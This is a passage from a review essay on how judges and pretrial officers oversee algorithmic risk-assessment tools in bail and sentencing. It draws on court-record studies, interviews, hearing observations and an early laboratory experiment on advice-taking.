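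A judge who diverts a 20-year-old with a high risk score may agree with the prediction but think the person doesn't deserve jail. A study that counts only later crimes would record some of these decisions as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason. They expect judges to be similarly reluctant to jail young people in bail decisions, where judges are legally supposed to consider only risk.

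Other departures are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, summarising the published Virginia study, report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges deviated from the advice. Only race was associated with harsher sentences, with Black defendants receiving longer ones. The working paper found no statewide increase in racial disparities, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same high scores.

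In Stevenson and Doleac's published simulations, strict adherence to the tool's recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have been slightly higher. The reoffending estimate assumes that people whom judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges locked up those who looked more dangerous in ways the score missed, the simulation understates the crime that strict adherence would have caused.

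After Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, their sentences fell on average, which was close to the opposite of what officials intended. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range, but the guidelines did not lower it for a low score. Defendants just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below it, but the average fell because judges became more lenient with people who had low scores.

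Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political blame. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They find it more satisfying than the alternative, that the scores persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because the tool only ranked defendants and gave no reoffending rates. Albright makes a similar suggestion based on a different state, decision and tool, which makes both somewhat more credible.

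### Judges who follow and judges who don't

State averages don't show how much individual judges vary. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that when a pretrial tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

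Judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The area a judge represented and the judge's age and previous occupation all helped predict who would follow the recommendations. Half of the variation was unexplained by anything the researchers observed about the judges. The tool's effect on a defendant therefore depends a good deal on which judge is on duty.

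The judges who followed the recommendations most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least. Reoffending rates did not differ between the two groups' defendants. These rates cover everyone assigned to a judge, including those the judge detained, so if the extra people released by high-following judges had committed many crimes, the rate for all their defendants should have been higher.

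The comparison is fair only if the two groups of judges received similar defendants. Judges who follow a release recommendation may be lenient people who would have released most of these defendants without a tool. In that case the figures are good evidence that the strict judges could safely release more people, but weaker evidence that giving them recommendations would lead them to do so. In a large southeastern county, Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found little sign that introducing a tool shortened detention or increased release without financial conditions, largely because judges often made more punitive decisions than it recommended.

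Anwar and colleagues also found that racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often. In Kentucky, a recommendation widened the racial gap because judges with more Black defendants followed it less. In both studies, defendants were worse off where judges set aside advice to release them. In Virginia, by contrast, disparities grew among the judges who responded most to the tool. The Virginia tool also made prison more likely for people with high scores, whereas the Kentucky recommendation only encouraged leniency.

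### Do these records rule out automation bias?

Court records show that judges often reject algorithmic recommendations. Even after Kentucky's law, judges demanded money or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was release without money bail. Virginia's judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, and in the Utah trial judges rejected most recommendations to release. In Kentucky and Virginia, the influence of the advice shrank over time. This is evidence against the idea that judges accept advice because a machine produced it, since they would then follow most recommendations, and habit would probably make them follow more over time.

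Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from such evidence that research does not suggest that judges over-rely on automated systems or use them as mental shortcuts. They think the decline in Virginia should calm the fear, common among lawyers, that risk tools cause automation bias, but they want more studies that follow judges over time.

Judges are not rubber-stamping these tools. But an override rate is an average, and a judge can override many recommendations in some kinds of case while accepting them uncritically in others. Suppose a judge receives 100 recommendations to release, rejects all 60 that involve a serious charge, and approves the other 40 without opening the file. If 10 of the 100 recommendations rest on a mistake in the record, at the same rate in both groups, the judge will reject 6 of them by luck and approve the other 4. The 60% override rate could be mistaken for independent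 review, even though the judge checked none of the recommendations. The RAND finding that judges put extra weight on the charge would fit this behaviour, but it would also fit a careful judge who thinks the tool undervalues the charge.

To detect over-reliance, researchers need cases in which the advice was wrong. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used calculation mistakes in sentencing guidelines. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the actual sentence tended to move in the same direction. The guidelines were a much simpler kind of tool, and judges may have followed them because of their legal standing. Still, the judges were acting on miscalculated advice, which is the kind of error a human check is supposed to catch.

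Court records are even less informative about errors of omission, because they don't show whether the judge read the officer's statement or only the rating.

A judge may also follow a recommendation to avoid criticism, even without trusting the tool or while privately thinking it is wrong about the defendant. Psychologists would not call this automation bias, though it is still over-reliance if the recommendation is wrong. Warning such a judge about automation bias would not help, but changing who has to answer for a bad outcome might alter the decision.

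Kentucky's recommendation encouraged judges to release defendants despite their fear of blame. If the advice were to detain, that fear would reinforce the recommendation, and departing from it would take more courage. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist expressed the same worry about a tool that flags patients at risk, asking, "you're just going to let them go?" Judges can also use a harsh score as cover, and the interviews in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describe judges who cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The Kentucky data can't show how strongly judges would defer to harsh advice, because the law made no recommendation for people rated high risk.

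Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge, and from a few tools. Spanish police use VioGén to score the risk of repeated domestic violence, and prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to score inmates. Police officers and prison staff check those scores, and they work within a chain of command, whereas an elected judge in Kentucky can ignore a recommendation by saying two words on the phone. The judge's habits are therefore a poor guide to how often an officer would contradict the official system.

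More capable AI would make agreement rates harder to interpret. Virginia's judges may have followed their tool less over time because it gave them little new information. Judges would have good reason to keep following a system that was right much more often, so they would agree with it more often. Researchers could not easily tell from court records alone whether those judges were still checking each case.

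## Court records on whose overrides improve decisions

To find out whose overrides improve decisions, researchers have to compare judges' choices with how defendants went on to behave.

Earlier research on judges' own predictions was discouraging. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. Using the model to choose whom to detain could have cut misconduct by up to about 25% without raising the number in jail.

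That study compared judges with a model, but a court that appoints an overseer needs to compare a tool alone with a tool whose advice a judge can override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The 2025 journal version reports the same main results.

### Well-informed judges with little time

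The records cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city used its own point system, which scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. It recommended release for all others, often with regular check-ins, and never recommended money bail.

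These judges had more help than many overseers. They were all trained in the scoring system, and their reports listed every factor behind the scores. The reports also included private information that the tool did not use, such as details of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from a pretrial officer about mental illness or a threat to a witness. But the judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes.

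Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. These figures count defendants as released if they got out before trial, including those who paid money bail. In 82% of the releases that went against a recommendation to detain, the judge had set money bail. Some of those judges may have expected the defendant to stay in jail, so the records probably include overrides that judges did not intend.

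### Separating skill from leniency

A judge may depart from a tool because they want to release more or fewer people, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests the judge's skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues isolate it by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80% who have the lowest scores. For each judge,

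difference = M(judge) − M(tool at the same release rate),

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. A positive difference means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the tool's would have.

Suppose that 1,000 defendants fall into five equal groups by score, and that 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 people in these groups would commit misconduct if released. If four judges each handled these same 1,000 cases, they might get the following results. (All the numbers are invented.)

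| Judge | People released | Misconduct among them | Tool at the same release rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 100 (12.5%) | 12.5% | 0 |
| B | 600 | 72 (12.0%) | 10.0% | +2.0 points |
| C | 800 | 88 (11.0%) | 12.5% | −1.5 points |
| D | 600 | 102 (17.0%) | 10.0% | +7.0 points |

Judge B has a slightly lower misconduct rate than Judge A, but only because B releases fewer people. The tool could have picked 600 safer defendants to release. Judge A is more lenient than B and exactly as good as the tool at ranking defendants. Judge C does better than the tool. Judge D does worse than random release, which gives a misconduct rate of 16% however many people are released.

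### Estimating what detained people would have done

The tool's column requires the outcomes of everyone with a low enough score, including people whom judges detained. This is the selective labels problem again, and the city's shift system helps address it. About 60 judges took turns covering the court day and night. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determined who got which judge, so each judge should have received a similar mix of defendants.

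Among defendants below a certain score, one judge might release 80%, another 90% and a third 98%. The third judge's misconduct rate must be close to the rate for the whole group, because that judge released almost everyone in it. At each of nine score cut-offs, Angelova and colleagues plotted every judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate under the tool would be 11.5% if it released the safest 69% of defendants, and 14.7% if it released everyone.

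The method assumes the line continues straight to 100%, but it usually has only a short way to go, because many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants. Without the line, the records would show only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool. The low figure assumes that every detained person would have committed misconduct if released, and the high figure assumes that none would have.

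In the raw figures, defendants committed more misconduct under about 76% of judges than they would have under the tool. Some of the other judges had probably just been lucky with their cases, and the last step corrected for this, which raised the estimate to 90%.

### Worse than the tool, and perhaps worse than chance

By this estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it (standard error 6.1 percentage points), and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rate, or about 300 extra offences a year. The study also found that 69% of judges did worse than random selection would have.

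The comparison of judges with the tool is much firmer than the comparison of judges with chance. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs, other definitions of misconduct and separate groups of defendants, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed between 74% and 98%. The share who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 percentage points and varies widely between versions, with 14% in felony cases and 80% in other cases.

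An earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), has the same main figures and includes a check on money bail. When the researchers counted only releases without money bail, nearly all judges still did worse than the tool, but only 8% did worse than chance. A judge who sets bail has to guess whether the defendant can pay, and a wrong guess may free a risky person or jail a safe one. Many of the worst results may therefore come from misjudging defendants' finances, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

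The overall averages also show that the comparison with chance is fragile. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The estimate has a standard error of one point, so the gap could easily be sampling error. Taken literally, the figures imply that about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean the judges were detaining the safer defendants.

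Even the firmer result should worry courts that rely on trained judges and transparent tools. Most of these judges made the tool's decisions less accurate, even though they knew how the scoring worked and could see every factor. The study can't show whether they would have done worse without the training.

### Credentials say little about skill

To find out what the better judges had in common, the researchers needed a larger group than the best 10%, which would be about six people. They counted a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%. Nineteen judges met this generous definition. Misconduct among the defendants they released was 1.5 points lower than under the tool, while for the other 43 judges it was 3.5 points higher. Some of that gap is luck, because the researchers sorted and measured the judges using the same cases.

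The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, so the better judges weren't simply following its recommendations more often. The table shows how much more or less likely judges with a given characteristic were to be in the high-skill group, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

| Characteristic | Difference in percentage points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
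| Above-median experience | +1 | −23 to +24 |
| Male | −10 | −40 to +20 |
| White | +12 | −26 to +49 |
| Registered Republican | +21 | −7 to +50 |
| Law degree | +18 | −6 to +42 |
| Former prosecutor | +3 | −37 to +43 |
| Former police officer | −25 | −48 to −2 |

Only a police background shows a statistically significant difference. The other ranges are too wide to rule out a large benefit from, say, a law degree. The study does show that none of these credentials reliably indicates skill.

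With eight characteristics to test, including the override rate, there is about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The police result also loses significance on this table's measure once the researchers account for the other characteristics. When they use each judge's actual difference from the tool instead of sorting judges into two groups, misconduct was about 2.5 points higher for former officers than for other judges, and the difference remained significant after the same adjustment. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide fast without weighing alternatives, but they have no direct evidence for this. A court would be unwise to bar former officers based on one city's records.

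### Using private information well

High-skill and low-skill judges treated the tool's inputs similarly. The two groups had almost identical release rates at every score, and both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. The difference in skill seems to come from how the judges used information other than those inputs.

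To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs. Its predictions represent what the judges would have decided if they had applied their usual habits consistently. For both groups, the predicted decisions would have led to slightly more misconduct than following the tool. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, and the low-skill judges' were worse. The high-skill judges therefore apparently had good reasons when they departed from their usual habits.

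Low-skill judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release people with an out-of-state address than similar people without one, while for high-skill judges the difference was about 3 points. An out-of-state address did not strongly predict misconduct. High-skill judges gave more weight to a violent charge against an adult, which was a strong predictor. But adding such facts to the model explained little more of either group's performance. The records therefore show that the better judges used informative evidence, but most of that evidence remains unidentified.

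In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the high-skill judges were more likely to rate mental health, substance abuse and financial resources as important in money bail decisions, and less likely to rate race and gender as important. These answers fit the court records, but they come from a small group describing its own behaviour.

The clearest example of bad private information is an unrelated crime. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent offence while on pretrial release. That case gave almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had made the original release decision. Even so, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic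 Research, shows a drop of about 12 points by the second shift. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed, although the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Most of the extra detentions were of people the tool had recommended releasing. Misconduct did not detectably fall, and release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had been shaken but had learned nothing useful about risk.

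Elections can also change how judges respond to advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct changed little, so public scrutiny made judges defer more to harsh advice without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. Kentucky's records could not be used to test this effect.

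### Did the judges want something else?

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have a goal other than reducing risk, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient with young people. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. That makes prediction a fairer test here than in sentencing, but judges may still care about other things. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* finds that judges' concerns about their own legitimacy affect how they use scores.

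Angelova and colleagues looked for signs of such goals. If judges did badly only because they favoured young defendants, they should do as well as the tool when only young defendants are compared. Among defendants aged 25 or younger, 84% of judges still did worse than the tool. Separate comparisons by race, education and type of charge gave similar results. These tests can't detect preferences based on facts the data don't record, such as a preference for sparing a parent who is a child's only carer.

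A concern for racial fairness does not explain the results either. Among white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of judges had a smaller gap in release rates than the tool did. High-skill judges tended to have smaller gaps, and according to the study's abstract, the best 10% of judges beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness. The link between skill and smaller gaps is weaker than it appears, because it disappears when the researchers use each judge's exact difference from the tool instead of dividing judges into two groups.

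The economist Ashesh Rambachan approached the problem of judges' goals differently in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, another study of New York City. He tested whether each judge's decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions, allowing for private information and for different views about how bad misconduct is compared with detention. The decisions of at least 20% of judges were inconsistent with accurate predictions even with these allowances. That figure counts only judges whose mistakes are hard to explain by either factor, so it is compatible with the finding that 90% of judges in another city did worse than a tool.

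Both studies are limited by how they measure outcomes. According to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan's study considers only whether released people came to their next court date. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told the outlet that algorithms often answer simple questions and ignore more important ones. In Angelova and colleagues' data, most misconduct consisted of new arrests. An arrest doesn't prove guilt, and whether someone is arrested depends partly on where police patrol. A judge who sensibly gives less weight to the arrest record of someone from a heavily policed area could look unskilled, because that person is also more likely to be arrested again.

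The share of judges who did worse than chance depends a lot on the outcome used. It was 20% when only missed court dates were counted and 84% when only new arrests were counted. The tool still did better than most judges on both measures.

The difference may also reflect the release conditions judges chose rather than predictive skill. High-skill judges set money bail less often and more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. If those conditions prevented offences, the defendants these judges released would commit less misconduct even if the judges were no better at predicting it. Choosing effective conditions would still be a valuable ability for a court, but it would call for different training.

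### Choosing overseers by their results

If credentials don't identify good overseers, a court could look at their past decisions. Some judges in this study seemed to be better overseers than others, and their performance was fairly stable. Those who did worse than the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do worse in the second half too, with an estimated correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

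It is much harder to tell which judges' overrides improve decisions. On average, each judge in the study handled about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With 500 people and a misconduct rate of 16%, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.6 percentage points. A judge's true rate could therefore easily be three points higher or lower than the recorded one, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the tool. Halving the error would take four times as many cases. Before allowing for noise, judges' performance in the first half of the data explained only 8% of the variation in the second half, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges.

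A court that certified overseers on such figures would therefore pass some poor judges and fail some good ones, especially if it had only a year of data. Smaller courts might never have enough cases. They would also need to assign cases nearly at random, because a judge who regularly gets harder cases will look worse than a colleague. The records are better for finding patterns across a whole court, such as a fall in releases after a violent case, which administrators can address without deciding who is at fault.

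In line with the earlier calculation, judges also find it harder to outperform a tool as it improves. Angelova and colleagues built a machine-learning model from the same inputs as the city's point system. It reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. The judges never saw the model's advice, so the comparison can't show how they would have responded to it. A model that also used the officer's statement and the pretrial officer's warnings would reduce the advantage that the best judges got from private information.

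## Interviews and observation in courts

Court records show what judges decided, but not whether they understood a score or even looked at it. To find out, researchers have to ask the judges or watch them work. Interview samples are small, practice differs from court to court, and people don't always describe their own work accurately, so these studies can't show how common a habit is. But they can reveal problems that a count of overrides would miss, such as a judge who doesn't know that the court has a tool.

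### What judges knew about their tools

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 people about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in July 2020. Fifteen were judges from five counties. Most of the others were probation officers or staff of the state's sentencing commission, which developed the tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. Some declined because they knew so little about the tool, so the sample probably overstates how much judges knew. Pruss also discloses having campaigned against such technology.

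The tool adds up points for age, gender, prior convictions and a few other facts, and sorts defendants into low, typical and high risk. The judge doesn't see the points or the category. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for typical-risk defendants. "Additional Information" means that the judge should consider ordering a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which might help the judge find people suited to an alternative to prison.

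Thirteen of the 15 judges had at least one false belief about the tool. Some thought it showed them risk scores, that it covered drink-driving cases, or that they had to do something to generate a result. One judge refused to believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. Only two judges regularly looked at the result, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

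The commission had planned six months of training, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic derailed the plan. More sessions might not have helped much, since one judge had an online training course running in the background while talking to Pruss.

The judges also had good reasons to ignore the tool. Five called it "useless" or "worthless", and none wanted to change their habits in ordering reports. Even a well-trained judge would have received a label that did not distinguish the safest defendants from the riskiest. The commission had planned to show judges the score and how the defendant compared with others, but dropped this after critics warned that the tool would reinforce racial bias. The change may have prevented some harm, but it left judges with almost nothing to check, and one asked for the missing information by saying "Show me the math".

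Pruss concludes that the way officials designed and introduced the tool explains its neglect better than distrust of algorithms does. Even judges who strongly supported other risk tools found little use for this one. Because the tool offered so little, its near-total neglect probably doesn't carry over to the PSA.

For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early, with training and technical support. All of the judges found some value in the tool, but their understanding of it was still limited. One said that data from a million cases showed that a person charged with burglary "isn't coming back with another burglary". A low score does not guarantee that, and the PSA does not predict burglary in particular. Another judge estimated that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the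 two together about 80%. The study did not test this estimate, and in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges made the tool's decisions worse when they overrode them.

The judges asked for validation results from their own courts. They also wanted ongoing training, particularly for new judges rotating through first-appearance court. One judge praised regular meetings at which probation staff explained changes in how the court used the PSA. The interviews can't show whether such meetings made anyone better at finding errors.

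Judges in both studies thought the tools would be most useful to less experienced colleagues. In Pennsylvania, nine of the 15 volunteered that judges dislike being told what to do, but excluded themselves. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges. One opened the interview by saying they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". A judge who sees a tool as a substitute for experience has little reason to learn how it works. In the mid-Atlantic city, though, experience was not a reliable sign of skill.

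### A shortcut and a shield

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there, a high share for research of this kind. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

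A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown described two ways of reading a high score. One was to look for the facts behind it and decide whether to agree. The other was to go straight to the number, which Brown did after running into court unprepared, with no time to read the file. Brown said scores were most useful then. An interviewer who asked only whether Brown understood the tool would have missed that Brown, who knew how to check a score, relied on scores most when there was no time to check them.

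Other judges decided case by case whether a score deserved attention. Judge Williams found only very high and very low scores helpful. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In court, Esthappan saw Garcia interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score, and detain the defendant because the case involved a gun with an extended magazine. Either override could be sound, since a weapon is the kind of private information that a tool may leave out. But the study has no data on how defendants later behaved, so it can't show whether the overrides reflected good judgement about risk or strong feelings about a charge.

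Fear of blame also affected how judges used scores. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might appear in it the next day. Judge Hall admitted to citing the risk score to justify decisions that victims opposed, such as releasing a defendant the victim wanted locked up. When a score didn't support their decision, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason. Esthappan stresses that judges used scores to legitimise harsh decisions, but Hall's example shows that they can also use them to defend lenient ones. This supports Albright's suspicion about Kentucky's judges, though the evidence comes from a different court.

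These judges often had few people to ask about a doubtful score. In three of the four counties, they said a shortage of public defenders left many defendants without a lawyer who could point out a wrong entry. In one county, the judges hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, and they doubted the scores more than judges elsewhere did. A judge who knows the officer can ask where an answer came from, though familiarity may also make the judge less likely to ask.

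### Minutes per case

Judges and lawyers told Esthappan that pretrial hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, usually about five. Observers who timed hearings have found similar lengths. Stemen and Griffin (2024), in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in Illinois before and after September 2023, when the state abolished cash bail and set stricter rules for detention. *Doing Without Cash Bail in Illinois* gives the average length for Cook County, which includes Chicago, in the first month of the new system.

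| Place and date | Type of hearing | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Four Illinois counties, June 2022 | Bail | 4–6 minutes |
| The same counties, September–December 2023 | All pretrial hearings | County medians of 4–7 minutes |
| The same counties, September–December 2023 | Prosecutor asks for detention | County medians of 10–30 minutes |
| Cook County, first month of the new law | Prosecutor asks for detention | Average of over 22 minutes |

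Unlike Illinois, most places in the United States hold only one short hearing soon after the arrest, sometimes without a defence lawyer, according to *More Free, More Fair, More Safe*.

The overseer has only part of a five-minute hearing to check the recommendation. The Civic Federation's *Observations of Cook County Felony Bond Court Hearings* (2022) describes hearings in Chicago before the reform. A prosecutor read out the alleged offence and the defendant's record, a defence lawyer described the defendant's circumstances, a pretrial officer announced the PSA score and recommendation, and the judge decided. If a judge spent just 30 seconds comparing each of the nine PSA entries with court records, it would take four and a half minutes. Looking up a doubtful conviction in another county, or asking a clerk whether the defendant had really missed a hearing, would take longer still. A five-minute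 hearing therefore leaves time only for a quick look for an obvious mismatch.

A judge's review can take longer than the hearing, because some judges can read the file beforehand. The Utah judges read it without holding a hearing. But one judge told Esthappan that the reports arrived as the clerk was calling the case.

Caseloads make longer hearings difficult. The Civic Federation and its volunteers recorded about 30 felony cases per weekday in Chicago's main bail courtroom in the summer of 2022. Thirty cases take two hours at four minutes each and would take 11 hours at 22 minutes each. Illinois made time for longer hearings by holding them only when a prosecutor asks for detention and keeping the rest short. A court could similarly limit score checks to some cases, but it would first need a rule for identifying those most likely to contain an error.

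Judges in Illinois also had more time after the reform. Before it, judges in the four counties gave no reasons for 49–88% of their bail decisions, depending on the county. When Cook County judges did give reasons, they most often mentioned the risk scores and whether the defendant was on probation or parole. After the reform, judges gave reasons in every detention case Stemen and Griffin observed, and were more likely to base them on facts the lawyers had raised. This is consistent with Judge Brown's account of relying on the score when rushed. But the new law also required specific findings, so the extra time alone may not explain the change.

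Later observers were less impressed. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on volunteers' notes from 167 detention hearings in Chicago in May and June 2025. Judges rarely questioned the police account that prosecutors read out, and often repeated it word for word. They detained 58.7% of the people with the lowest PSA scores and put another 21.7% on electronic monitoring.

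Segal and colleagues take this as a sign that judges were disregarding the scores. They belong to a network that campaigned for the reform, and the sample covers only people whom prosecutors wanted to detain, so low-scoring defendants in it may have faced unusually serious allegations. About two thirds of the cases were for illegal gun possession, which is not among the PSA's nine factors, so the judges may have had a reason to depart from the score. It is more worrying that they seldom tested the allegation, since a longer hearing helps only if the overseer uses it to ask questions.

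### The officer who works before the judge

All this assumes that the judge checks the tool. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied people who handle the score before the judge does, mainly the pretrial officers who collect the facts, enter them and write the report. Riley interviewed 26 pretrial supervisors and data analysts across 11 states, then 48 people in Virginia, including 16 public defenders and officers from many of the state's pretrial agencies. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and watch bail hearings.

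Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from the sentencing score that Stevenson and Doleac studied, depends partly on an interview in jail. Officers interpreted the questions differently. One counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, including informal work. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse, with no limit on how long ago it took place. A judge who reads "unemployed" in the report can't tell which definition the officer used.

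Sometimes no interview takes place. Officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported refusals to avoid the work of arranging interviews. The defendant then arrives in court without a score, and a public defender told Riley that a note calling the defendant uncooperative counts against them.

The PSA needs no interview, which removes some of this variation, but someone still has to decide which offences count as violent. Riley heard from a manager in a state where counties made that decision differently. For example, a 30-year-old with a pending charge and a prior non-violent conviction would have two points towards the violence flag. If the county classifies the current charge as violent, two more points bring the total to four and the flag appears. If the county next door classifies the same charge as non-violent, the flag does not appear, even though both reports add up the points correctly.

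Other differences are deliberate. One Virginia officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, the officer would "go back and play with it", changing the answers on employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. In the few cases where it did, the officer kept the change if it seemed legitimate. One answer can be enough to change the recommendation, as with Kentucky's former point table.

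Riley calls all such interventions overrides and describes them by four features: whether rules govern them (formality), whether they leave a record that leads back to an officer (traceability), who can see them (observability), and whether they break an explicit rule (enforceability). The table applies these features to three practices in Virginia.

| What the officer does | Formality | Traceability | What the judge can see | Enforceability |
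|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the recommendation | Official procedure | Entry in the case system with a written reason | The officer's recommendation and reason | State guidelines cap overrides at 15% |
| Adds aggravating or mitigating facts without an override | Official option | Written text | The text | Doesn't count towards the cap |
| Changes an answer to move the recommendation | None | Probably only the final answer | Only the final answer | Difficult, because the definitions are loose |

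The 15% cap applies to overrides, the most visible practice, so it may push officers towards the less visible ones. Riley found that officers could get around the cap by writing explanations to the court instead.

Officers' reasons for intervening resemble those of judges. One opposed releasing homeless heroin users who might die, although the tool predicts only missed hearings and new arrests. Others feared blame. One officer recommended against bail in rape cases whatever the tool advised, saying "let the judge override me". This is risky because a judge who also fears blame may read the recommendation as a professional warning about this defendant and follow it to avoid blame, without either of them having decided whether the defendant is dangerous.

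The pretrial officer may therefore be the most important overseer for catching errors in the inputs. The officer can search the databases, talk to the defendant and phone an employer, while the judge usually receives only the finished answers. Training in how to interpret a score would not enable a judge to notice that an officer had changed one of those answers. A more complex AI system that drew on interview notes would depend on even more of the officer's judgements, and a faithful explanation of its output would repeat them as facts.

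Riley's account also makes evidence from court records harder to interpret. Where officers can change the tool's recommendation before it reaches the court, a judge who departs from the changed version may be restoring the tool's original advice. Researchers who have only the final report would count that as an override of the tool.

Kentucky reduced the variation by having PSA scores calculated in state-run call centres, where staff are easier to train and supervise. Its officers still write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and can stress the facts that favour release or detention. Riley warns against trying to remove this discretion entirely, because closer surveillance has downsides for staff and an officer's judgement can help in unusual cases that the tool's data hardly cover.

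## Laboratory experiments on explanations

Courts that use risk scores seldom vary the explanation that comes with them, and the Wisconsin and Utah trials did not vary it either. In a laboratory, researchers can give all participants the same advice and explain it to only some, knowing which advice is wrong. But the participants are usually members of the public answering questions online.

### What a bare score does

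Early experiments tested scores without explanations. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green, who later reviewed oversight policies, and Yiling Chen recruited 554 online workers. Each read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A random 304 of them also saw a score from a model that the researchers had built to resemble court tools, with an AUC of 0.67. Each estimate earned

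reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a defendant who missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while the model alone earned 0.807. Advice therefore helped, but people would have done better to copy it.

People with the score did roughly as well as someone could by giving the same answer every time without reading the profiles. Answering "50%" every time earns 0.75 regardless of what the defendants do. In the full data, 29.8% of defendants missed court or were arrested, so answering "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79 if the profiles were similar to the full data.

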